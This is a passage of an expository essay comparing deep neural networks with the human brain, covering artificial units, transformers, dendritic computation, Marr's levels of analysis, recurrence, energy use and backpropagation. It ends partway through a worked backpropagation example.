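# Deep neural networks and the human brain: what the networks capture, what they miss, and what follows for machine understanding

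## What is being compared

A deep network is a computer program made of many simple elements arranged in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. Its makers train it on examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of its connections until the output is good enough, rather than writing down the rules it follows. Deep networks now recognise faces, translate, write software and answer questions in fluent prose. The human brain does such things with about 86 billion nerve cells, and the earliest simulated networks were rough models of those cells. People have asked ever since how closely such networks resemble the brain.

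A network and a person may both identify an otter in a photograph without processing the image in similar ways. A difference in processing would not show that the network had failed. Before any experiment can count as evidence for or against a similarity, we need to know what each system consists of and what "the same" would mean.

### Units, layers and training

The basic element of a deep network is the unit, a simulated and much simplified neuron (nerve cell). It takes in several numbers and gives out one:

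y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. Each weight w sets how strongly its input affects the total, and a negative weight makes a positive input lower it. The constant b, the bias, raises or lowers the total. The function f turns the total into the output. A common choice of f leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

A unit might have inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.1, and a bias of −0.2. The total is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, the total drops to −0.4 and the output drops to zero. The unit works as a crude detector that responds to its first and third inputs unless the second is strong.

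A layer is a set of units side by side, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The function f is simple, but without it a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Suppose the correct output for those first inputs was 0.9, so the unit's output of 0.5 is 0.4 too low. A simple training rule changes each weight by a hundredth of the error times the input on that weight, and the bias by a hundredth of the error. The weights become 0.804, −0.598 and 0.108, the bias becomes −0.196, and the output rises to 0.525. The change is deliberately small because the same weights are used for every other example, and a large change to fit one would make the output worse for the rest. Training repeats such corrections over millions or billions of examples. In networks with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation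 calculates how each weight should change.

Two network designs often appear in comparisons with the brain. One is the convolutional network, which suits images. Each unit in its first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, say three pixels by three, and the network applies the same nine weights at every position. Weights that detect a vertical edge in one corner therefore also detect vertical edges everywhere else. Later layers combine edges into corners and textures, and those into parts of objects.

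The other design is the transformer, which most language models use. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and then refines that list layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". For the token "it", attention computes how relevant each of the other available tokens is, and mixes their lists into the list for "it" in those proportions. If "class" gets a large share, the list for "it" comes to carry information about the class. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new shares for every sentence.

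A language model's first training task is to predict the next token in a text. Given "To be or not to", it should assign a high probability to "be". Training on trillions of words this way produces what Millière and Buckner call a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers.

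### Neurons, cortex and the visual pathway

A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites, and a long fibre called the axon. Other neurons contact it at thousands of junctions called synapses, mostly on the dendrites. When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending cell usually releases a chemical that raises the receiving cell's voltage (excitation) or lowers it (inhibition). The dendrites collect these voltage changes and partly process them on the way to the cell body. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down the axon to the next synapses. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input generally produces more spikes per second, not larger ones.

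In the usual comparison, a unit's output corresponds to a neuron's firing rate, a weight to the strength of a synapse, and training to lasting change in synapses. The comparison is loose because nothing in the formula above represents the timing of single spikes or processing within the dendrites.

Much of what people mean by thinking depends on the cortex, a folded sheet a few millimetres thick that covers the brain's two hemispheres. Its regions specialise to a degree, and researchers understand the visual regions best. Signals from the eye pass through a relay deep in the brain to area V1, at the back of the head. The route most important for recognising objects then runs forward through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, low on the side of the brain.

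From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in V1, first in cats. They found cells that were excited by light in one small part of the visual field and suppressed by light in a neighbouring strip, so they responded most strongly to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Later in the visual pathway, neurons respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated things. In 1972, Charles Gross and colleagues reported cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that seemed to respond to hands. Convolutional networks also detect edges first and objects later, partly because Kunihiko Fukushima based their forerunner, the neocognitron (1979), on Hubel and Wiesel's findings.

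### A shared origin and a parting of ways

The inheritance goes back further, to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which started from the all-or-none character of the spike. A neuron either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false. So a cell that needs two active inputs to fire computes "and", while one that needs only one computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts found that this kind of logic, with some additions for nets that contain loops, could describe the behaviour of every such net. They also found that any logical expression meeting certain conditions had a net that behaved as it described. The connections in their calculus were fixed, though both men knew that learning alters real ones.

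The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" with a retina of sensory points, a middle population of cells connected to the retina largely at random, and a few response cells. A middle cell fired when excitation minus inhibition reached a threshold. Cells that took part in a response gained influence, which made the same response more likely the next time the stimulus appeared. The machine stored what it learned in its connections, as deep networks still do, rather than keeping a picture of what it had seen.

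Perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "one or the other but not both". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert emphasized this limit in 1969, and interest in neural networks fell in the United States. It revived in the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers and researchers known as connectionists adopted them as models of the mind.

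McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the connectionists' 1986 book, with the question "What makes people smarter than machines?" Their answer was the brain's architecture, which lets many vague constraints act on one another at once. They describe McClelland reaching from his keyboard for a small knob beside a coffee mug. His hand turned upside down just in time to miss the mug, in a posture determined jointly by the knob, the mug, the terminal and the joints of his arm. They argued that neurons are too slow to work through such constraints one after another. But they were cognitive scientists who wanted an accurate account of human psychology, and they wrote that the models' likeness to physiology was not their main reason for liking them.

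Engineers then moved further from the brain by using the mathematical operations available on digital computers, a far richer range than networks of neurons allow, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out. The transformer has no precursor in physiology comparable to Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Renato Duarte, a neuroscience researcher at the University of Coimbra, judges in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the resemblance to the brain is "now mostly conceptual". His citation analysis found a real and growing but narrow link between the fields, with mostly tools passing from AI to neuroscience and largely classical concepts passing the other way. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like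 that at all".

Some researchers want to bring neuroscience and AI back together. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for investment in research that joins the two fields, arguing that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI. But this shared history is weak evidence of how similar networks and brains are now, because systems with a common origin may work differently and unrelated systems may arrive at the same method.

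### Three levels, and three senses of "capture"

The standard tool for deciding what counts as the same method comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT in the 1970s. He had grown dissatisfied with the discoveries of single-cell recording, observing that finding a neuron that detects hands did not enable anyone to program a hand-detector. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), he proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and what physical mechanism carries them out.

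A child, for example, can add 47 and 38 on her fingers by counting up 38 from 47. On paper, she can add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. A pocket calculator also gives 85. All three compute the same function. The paper method and the calculator may also share an algorithm, since many calculators add decimal digits and carry, but one uses a brain and a pencil and the other uses transistors. The child's two methods use different algorithms but the same brain. Systems that match at any one level can therefore differ at the others. Marr called the levels coupled, "but only loosely".

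(They are not levels of size, with cells at the bottom and whole brains at the top. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) take care to separate the two ideas.)

The claim that a deep network captures some human ability can therefore mean three things:

- **Same function.** The network gives the outputs a person would give, across the whole range of inputs that the ability covers, unfamiliar ones included.
- **Same algorithm.** It gets there through similar intermediate representations and steps.
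- **Same mechanism.** Parts with similar causal roles, in a similar arrangement, carry out those steps.

Each calls for different evidence. To compare functions, researchers compare answers. Algorithms are harder to identify, but errors and response times can reveal them. A child who adds by counting on her fingers takes longer when the second number is larger, and her wrong answers tend to be off by one. If she adds in columns, she may forget to carry and be off by ten. Marr applied this kind of evidence to two algorithms he devised with Tomaso Poggio for the same computational problem, matching the images from the left and right eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and favoured the second.

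The same reasoning applies to language models. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. A person who counts one by one has no such trouble with 29, so GPT-4 was evidently not counting the way people do. On other tasks, it made errors much like people's. Its estimates of the chance that something would happen and the chance that it would not failed to add up to one, and its errors in combining such judgements formed a pattern similar to the human one. This similarity suggests that GPT-4 used a human-like procedure but does not establish it, because a model trained on human writing could reproduce human errors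 through a different process.

Mechanism is the hardest of the three to pin down. In the strict sense, no program on a silicon chip has the same physical mechanism as a brain, so the comparison would end there. Ku and colleagues instead count a network's units and circuits as its implementation, although these are themselves parts of a program. This looser sense is more useful for most purposes, because it lets us ask whether units and their connections do the job of neurons and synapses. However, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which concerns consciousness in AI, argues that Marr's bottom level lumps together a system's causal structure, its functions as a living organism and its coupling with an environment. A network might match a brain's causal structure but lack the other two, which a comparison of units with neurons leaves out.

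Whether two systems use the same algorithm also depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. Researchers have trained many small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Teams that examined these networks disagreed about how they work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks' circuits differ but all implement a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, a network and a brain can also match at one level of description and differ at another.

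Marr's scheme also assumes that brains compute, which is still disputed. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether they do. Someone who rejects the assumption can still compare behaviour and anatomy, but has little use for the idea of a shared algorithm.

### What "distinctive" could mean

People who doubt that networks match the mind often point to abilities that the networks lack, but these abilities may not be unique to humans. The 1986 list from McClelland and colleagues of things people did far better than machines includes perceiving objects in natural scenes, language, memory, planning and learning from experience. Animals in general share several of these. A rat that falls ill once after eating a new food may avoid that food from then on. A squirrel judges leaps between branches that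 would be difficult for most robots. Simple forms of recognition are found even in frogs. Marr quotes Horace Barlow's account of cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small, dark, moving disc, a stimulus that makes an intact frog turn, jump and snap.

Physical skill and the ability to learn from little data may therefore distinguish brains in general, including those of squirrels, from machines. A network without these abilities lacks something important, but not something specific to humans.

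Other candidates are more particular to people, at least in degree: using language to form an open-ended range of sentences, combining known ideas into new ones, and using explicit rules that one person can state and another can follow. Descartes thought that no conceivable machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. As Millière and Buckner note, language models now appear to challenge that claim, and the leading ones match or exceed human scores on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Machines have made great progress in the abilities that seemed most exclusively human, and a rat's ability to learn from one bad meal may be harder to reproduce than these.

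## Neurons, wiring and energy

The formula for a unit leaves out the processing in a neuron's dendrites, and a very small problem shows why that could matter.

### A problem one unit cannot solve

"Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Many staircase lights work this way. The lamp is on when the switches at the top and bottom are in different positions, and off when they match.

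Take a threshold unit that gives 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than b, and 0 otherwise. (Here b is a threshold, so raising it makes the unit harder to switch on, whereas raising a bias makes it easier.) Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ is greater than b.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ is greater than b.
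- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ is at most b.

If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than b, their sum is greater than 2b. Since b is not negative, 2b is at least as large as b, so the sum is greater than b. This contradicts the last condition, which requires the sum not to exceed b. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

The proof depends on the fact that a larger total can never switch the unit off. Engineers solve the problem by adding units. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third fires when the first is on and the second is off. A single unit can also solve the problem if its function is changed. With both weights set to 1, the four possible inputs give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unit needs to respond to a total of 1 but not to a total of 2. Some human dendrites have this kind of response.

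In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They recorded from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in the second and third of its six layers. They placed one electrode in the cell body and another in the long dendrite that rises towards the surface of the brain, then injected current into the dendrite. The dendrite produced its own electrical pulses, carried by calcium. These pulses were largest when the current just reached the threshold for triggering them, and they shrank as the current increased. On the average curve, a current 39% above threshold gave a pulse a little over a third of the full height.

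In one cell, injecting 260 or 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. Injecting more current into the cell body itself produced more spikes, as usual. The dendrite's weaker response to stronger current often did not carry over to the cell body, however. Dendritic pulses triggered spikes at the cell body in 17 of 37 cells. Of 12 cells in which they did so repeatedly, only four fired less when the dendritic current was stronger.

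The "exclusive or" comes from a simulation. Gidon and colleagues reconstructed one neuron in software and placed two groups of 25 synapses on the same stretch of dendrite. Either group alone set off a large dendritic pulse, and both together set off a small one. In their scheme the cell body then computes a plain "or", so the neuron as a whole can still fire when both groups are active. The recordings show that a dendrite has the kind of response needed for "exclusive or", and the simulation shows that the dendrite could use this response to compute it. People often overstate this evidence by citing the study as showing that a human neuron computes "exclusive or".

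Li, Sun and Zang (2026) simulated three human neurons in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* and found that the cell body could fire for either group of inputs alone and stay silent for both together, provided the synapses were active at irregular, independent moments. The effect broke down when all the synapses were active at once. Nobody yet knows what these dendrites do in a working brain. Matthew Larkum, who led the 2020 study, said in a report carried by ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species either, so they may not be special to humans.

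### How complicated is one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) looked for the smallest deep network that could reproduce how a cortical neuron, with its thousands of synapses, responds to input. They started with a detailed simulation that calculates the voltage along every branch of a pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random patterns of incoming spikes and recorded its output. They then used backpropagation to train a deep network to predict, from the same incoming spikes, whether the simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond.

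As a trial run, the researchers trained a network to imitate a far simpler model neuron, one that only sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. One hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was enough. The detailed cell needed seven layers, each with 128 units at every time step. This network scored a millisecond in which the cell fired above one in which it didn't about 99% of the time. The version published in *Neuron* in 2021 gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of the networks used about 1,000 units to imitate one neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

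Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These molecules sit on the receiving side of many excitatory synapses and pass much current only if the voltage around them is already raised. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore strengthen one another's effect. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so an input's effect depends on what arrived nearby shortly before. A single set of weights can't express this, because each weight gives its input the same influence whatever the other inputs are doing. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it just as well.

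The number of layers measures how hard a neuron is to imitate with one particular kind of network. It does not show that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as a unit, or that it is a small deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues called their figure an upper bound and published their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

The original network kept no memory from one millisecond to the next, so it had to recompute everything from a long record of past inputs. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that carries forward a handful of slowly fading quantities, much as a cell carries forward its voltage and ion concentrations. This model predicted the same simulated cell's spikes about as accurately with roughly 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the original network. A variant that first added up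 the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch does, needed about 8,000.

The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels. An ordinary unit with that many inputs has 1,278 weights and a bias, so by this crude count the cell is about six times as complicated as a unit, far short of 1,000 times. Yet the smaller model could not be reduced to a weighted sum. It needed between 10 and 20 of its fading quantities, and its predictions got much worse when Spieler and colleagues simplified the way it combined inputs. A single cortical neuron has a short memory and its inputs interact, but neither property requires many layers.

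(The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that all this compares a model with a model. Nobody can record everything that goes into and comes out of a living neuron, and the real cell may be more complicated than its simulation.)

Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-layer network to imitate each of 24 simulated neurons. They scored a neuron 0 if the network ranked its firing and non-firing moments correctly 99.9% of the time, and 1 if the network did so 90% of the time. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the higher human scores mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to denser, more strongly nonlinear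 NMDA receptors. Recordings from living tissue complicate the explanation based on NMDA receptors, because the wider dendrites of human cells in layers 2 and 3 produce fewer large NMDA-driven pulses than rodent dendrites do.

### Can extra units make up the difference?

If three simple units can compute "exclusive or", and 1,000 can imitate a pyramidal neuron, then a network can match a complicated cell by using more simple units. von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), who think dendrites are essential, concede in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that the equivalence between dendritic neurons and deep networks could count against the need for dendrites, since it gives no example of anything that networks of simple units cannot do.

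The reply is correct about which functions a network can compute, but it doesn't cover the resources the extra units need or how the two systems learn.

The most careful comparison of resource use offers some support to both sides. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the units of a standard image-recognition network with units that had several branches. Each branch summed its own inputs and applied its own function, and the unit sent out the total of its branches. The researchers kept the number of weights constant to make the comparison fair. For example, a layer with eight inputs and eight ordinary units has 64 weights. A layer with four inputs and four units of four branches each also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but it passes on four numbers instead of eight.

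On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the branched network performed about as well as the standard one as long as it had at least a quarter as many units. This was still true after Wu and colleagues removed 85% of the weights. The branches let the network do the same work while sending fewer signals, which take a lot of energy in both brains and computers, but they did not make it more capable for its size.

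In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) found that networks with dendrite-like structure beat ordinary ones on several image tasks with far fewer adjustable weights. Wu and colleagues, who include Poirazi, think such gains come largely from sparse wiring, in which each branch receives only some of the inputs, and not from extra processing in the branches.

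The choice of training settings can also create a misleading gap. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), networks of simple units seemed to get worse with depth, with accuracy falling from 48.6% with one layer to 39.7% with five. When each training step was ten times as large, the five-layer version reached 48.9%. Branching trees still scored about two percentage points higher at three to five layers in networks where inhibition worked by shunting, which reduces the effect of other inputs instead of subtracting from the total.

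Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether a network with a fixed number of weights performs better with many simple units or fewer complicated ones. They used units like the ones they had used to imitate a cortical cell. On a task of predicting text letter by letter, the best design lay between the extremes. When they quadrupled the number of weights in the main layer, the best design they tested went from 512 units with 15 memory quantities each to 1,024 units with 25 each. Very simple units are therefore not obviously the best choice, although the result covers a single family of networks, and the number of weights doesn't measure the resources needed to build and maintain a living cell.

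Substituting a group of ordinary units for a neuron looks weakest as an account of learning. In the network that imitated the rat neuron, only the first layer of weights corresponds to synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues treat the remaining layers as a description of parts of the cell that learning does not alter. A group of 1,000 ordinary units whose weights can all change can start with the same output as the neuron and still change quite differently with experience.

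*Avoiding Catastrophe* suggests that dendrite-like branches can help a network learn several tasks at once. It compared a network whose units had these branches with ordinary networks that had 500,000 and then 1.7 million more weights. The branched network did far better, because corrections for one task did less damage to the weights needed for another. It was also designed to keep most of its units inactive at any moment, so the improvement can't be credited to the branches alone. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning in the brain, since a separate compartment can keep a teaching signal apart from the cell's ordinary input.

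### Loops in the visual system

Signals in a standard convolutional network travel only from the image towards the answer, whereas signals in the brain's visual pathway also travel back. The inferior temporal cortex sends fibres to earlier areas such as V4, and neurons within each area excite and inhibit one another. These looping connections, called recurrent, let the initial response to an image affect how the image is processed next.

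Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where primates need recurrent loops to recognise objects, even though people and monkeys recognise most objects so fast that the loops might seem unnecessary. For *Evidence that Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior*, they showed people, monkeys and a feedforward convolutional network the same 1,320 pictures of ten objects, many against unrelated backgrounds. They selected hundreds that the primates recognised well and the network did not, along with a control set that both recognised well. The primates found the two sets equally easy.

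The team then recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and measured how soon the activity contained enough information to identify the object as accurately as the animal did. This took about 30 milliseconds longer for the pictures the network got wrong. A signal needs roughly ten milliseconds to get from one visual area to the next, so the delay leaves time for a few more exchanges of signals between areas. The network's units also predicted the early part of the cortical response much better than the late part.

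A delay doesn't prove there is a loop, because signals might travel more slowly for some images. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) found stronger evidence by temporarily silencing a region at the front of monkeys' brains that exchanges signals with the inferior temporal cortex. Late activity in the inferior temporal cortex became less informative, and the monkeys got worse at recognising objects, especially in the images that needed more time.

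The 2019 study also found that much deeper feedforward networks and a shallower network with loops both predicted the late responses better than shallow feedforward networks did. As in the argument about extra units, a feedforward network can copy a circuit that processes a signal four times by using four sets of layers with identical weights. A loop saves space in the skull by reusing the same neurons. It can also run for longer on a hard image, while a feedforward network performs the same number of steps on every image.

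### Does a language model have a loop?

A language model writes one token, adds it to the text so far, and processes the longer text to produce the next. In its survey of network designs, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) places the transformer among models that work through a sequence in steps, because generating text this way can be described as recurrent.

A single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its working can take as many passes as the problem needs. In this respect it is like a looped circuit, because it can run for longer on harder problems and use earlier results in later steps.

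However, the loop differs in what it returns, which is one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, carrying at most about 17 bits of information. The model also keeps internal results from all the earlier tokens, and attention gives each new token access to them, layer by layer. But in the usual design these results pass from a higher layer to a lower one only through the token itself, and the model never revises them.

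In the sentence "The old man the boats", most readers take "man" as a noun, reach "the boats", and have to go back and read "man" as a verb. A typical language model computes its internal lists of numbers for "man" when it has seen only "The old man", and it doesn't change them afterwards. It can still get the right reading, because the new lists it computes for "boats" and later tokens can take account of the whole sentence. In the visual cortex, by contrast, later activity changes the responses of the same cells while the same image is being processed. A language model's loop is more like making notes and reading them back.

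Deep networks can also contain loops. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that runs a block of layers a variable number of times before it writes each token. Designers leave such a loop out of most widely used language models, partly because networks without one are easier to train in parallel.

### Spikes, cell types and chemical signals

A unit's output is usually compared to a neuron's firing rate, which leaves out the pattern of the spikes. Five spikes in a tenth of a second give a rate of 50 per second, whether they are evenly spaced or come in a burst. Al Mubasher and Awad contrast rate codes with codes in which the timing of spikes matters, such as how soon the first spike follows a stimulus or whether two cells fire together.

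Even the simplest spiking model is sensitive to timing. Suppose each input adds 1 to a cell's voltage, the cell fires at 1.5, and the voltage leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so about 37% of an input is left after 20 milliseconds. Two inputs 2 milliseconds apart raise the voltage to about 1.9, so the cell fires, but two inputs 40 milliseconds apart raise it to only 1.14, so the cell does not fire. Two inputs make the cell fire only if they arrive within about 14 milliseconds of each other. A network of ordinary units has to represent timing in some other way, such as by giving each moment its own input.

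Hearing is the clearest case of a brain relying on the precise timing of spikes. Animals locate a sound partly from the difference in when it reaches each ear, which is well under a thousandth of a second. It is much less clear how far the cortex uses precise timing for reasoning or language, and the success of networks without spikes suggests that such abilities can exist without it.

Brains contain many types of cell, while most layers of a deep network contain one type of unit. Siletti and colleagues (2023) sorted cells from across the adult human brain by their active genes and found 461 main groups with more than 3,000 subgroups. In the cortex, the broadest division is between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A cortical neuron normally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, whereas a unit in a network can have positive weights on some outgoing connections and negative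 weights on others. Some inhibitory cells act near a neuron's cell body and control whether it fires, and some act on its dendrites and weaken particular inputs. Others inhibit other inhibitory cells, so the neurons those cells would have suppressed can fire more easily.

This arrangement means that inhibition can make a dendrite more active, an effect that is easy to miss if inhibition is treated as a negative weight. In the simulated human neuron of Gidon and colleagues, two groups of excitatory inputs together were too strong to produce a full dendritic pulse. Adding inhibition restored the pulse by lowering the voltage into the range where the dendrite responds best.

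Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, change circuits on a larger scale. Many spread through the tissue and affect large numbers of cells at once. Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe their action as slow and not very specific, which makes them poor at carrying detailed instructions, but they are good at changing how a circuit works. In crabs, a group of about 30 neurons controls the rhythmic movements of the stomach, and Eve Marder and others have shown that different neuromodulators make the same neurons produce different rhythms. We therefore could not tell which rhythm the circuit was producing from a complete wiring diagram alone.

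Deep networks have partial counterparts to neuromodulators. An extra input can specify which task a network should perform, and a few numbers can scale the activity of whole layers up or down. Instructions given to a language model affect everything it writes afterwards without changing its weights. Nobody knows whether these mechanisms can do everything neuromodulators do, because the functions of neuromodulators are not fully understood.

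### What it costs to run a brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptop chargers supply. Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Training a large network takes far more energy than a human brain uses in 20 years. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025), a pair of openly released language models, lists 7.38 million hours of work on chips rated at 700 watts each. That comes to about 5,200 megawatt-hours, about what 1,500 brains use in 20 years, without counting cooling, the rest of the servers or any abandoned experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours, enough for nearly 90,000 brains over the same period.

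People can reasonably disagree about what to compare a network's training energy with. A child's brain begins with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network begins with random weights. A brain also needs a body to live, and the rest of the body uses several times as much energy as the brain. A developer can train a model once and copy it to any number of machines, while every person has to grow up separately. Divided among a hundred million users, the energy used to train Grok 4 comes to about 3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than a week.

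Elsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so the brain of someone who takes five minutes to write an equivalent answer uses about seven times as much energy as the prompt. A model that works for hours on a programming task uses far more than the median prompt, though the person it replaces might have needed days. The common claim that brains are far more efficient than AI is right about training, but by 2025 it was already wrong for many written answers.

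### Chips or algorithms?

The energy used in training is the number of operations, which depends on the algorithm and the data, multiplied by the energy per operation, which depends mostly on the hardware. Both can be estimated for Llama 4. Its two models each used about 17 billion weights per token and were trained on about 62 trillion tokens in total, far more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to produce the output and four to work out the corrections. That makes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, at about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each.

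A brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each is active once a second on average, about 6 × 10²² synaptic events occur in 20 years, each using about 0.2 picojoules. On these figures, the training run performed 100 times as many operations and used 15 times as much energy on each, which together give the ratio of 1,500. More of the gap would then be due to the algorithm and the data than to the chips.

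But this division treats one event at a synapse as equal to one multiplication or addition in a chip. If interactions in the dendrites make each event worth ten operations, the algorithm's share falls to a factor of 10 and the hardware's rises to 150. If each event is worth a hundred, the hardware accounts for the whole gap. The overall ratio stays the same, but how it splits between algorithm and hardware depends on how complicated a neuron is. Estimates of that complexity have ranged from the equivalent of about a thousand artificial units down to only a few times as many parameters as a single unit has.

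The reason for the hardware's share is better understood. Ordinary computers keep numbers in memory and do arithmetic elsewhere. Wu and colleagues quote figures of about 20 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much, for fetching them from memory outside the chip. If a chip made such a fetch for every operation, it would use more than 400 times the 3 picojoules worked out above. Training avoids most of this energy use because a chip fetches a weight once and applies it to many examples. The brain doesn't need to fetch weights, because a synapse stores its own strength and acts on the signal where it is. Sending spikes along fibres does take energy, which the brain limits by sending few of them. The branched units that did the same work with fewer outgoing signals would reduce the energy used for signalling in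 either system.

Better software can greatly reduce the energy that existing machines use. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and they credit Google's work on software efficiency. This saving did not require a new kind of computer, so a good part of the energy used in 2024 was not inherent to computing on silicon.

Copying the brain's algorithm would not automatically save energy either, because hardware and algorithm depend on each other. Today's AI chips are fastest when they apply the same operation to large, full blocks of numbers, which is how deep networks work. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that a network in which a few cells fire at irregular moments leaves much of such a chip idle. Some experimental chips suit brain-like networks much better because they store weights beside the circuits that use them and compute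 only when a spike arrives. So far, however, the largest and most capable networks have been trained with backpropagation on conventional chips.

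## How connections are changed by learning

Backpropagation solves a problem that brains also face, credit assignment, which is finding the connections that caused an error or a success. When a tennis player serves into the net, some of the synapses that produced the swing should change and most should stay as they are, but seeing the ball in the net does not show which ones.

With one layer of weights, learning is easy because each weight can change in proportion to the error times its input. In a deep network, a weight near the input affects the output only through the weights in later layers.

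### Backpropagation on two weights

The smallest network with this difficulty is a chain. An input x passes through a weight w₁ to a middle unit, and that unit's output h passes through a second weight w₂ to give the answer y:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h = w₂w₁x

Suppose x is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and the correct answer is 2. The middle unit gives 0.5 and the network gives 1, which is 1 too low.

Training needs a single number for how bad an answer is. A common choice is half the squared error, E = ½(y − 2)², which comes to 0.5. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which E changes as that weight increases. Backpropagation starts from the output, where E changes at a rate of y − 2 = −1, and works towards the input:

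- Raising w₂ raises y at a rate of h = 0.5, so the gradient of w₂ is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- Raising h raises y at a rate of w₂ = 2, so the error at the middle unit is −1 × 2 = −2.
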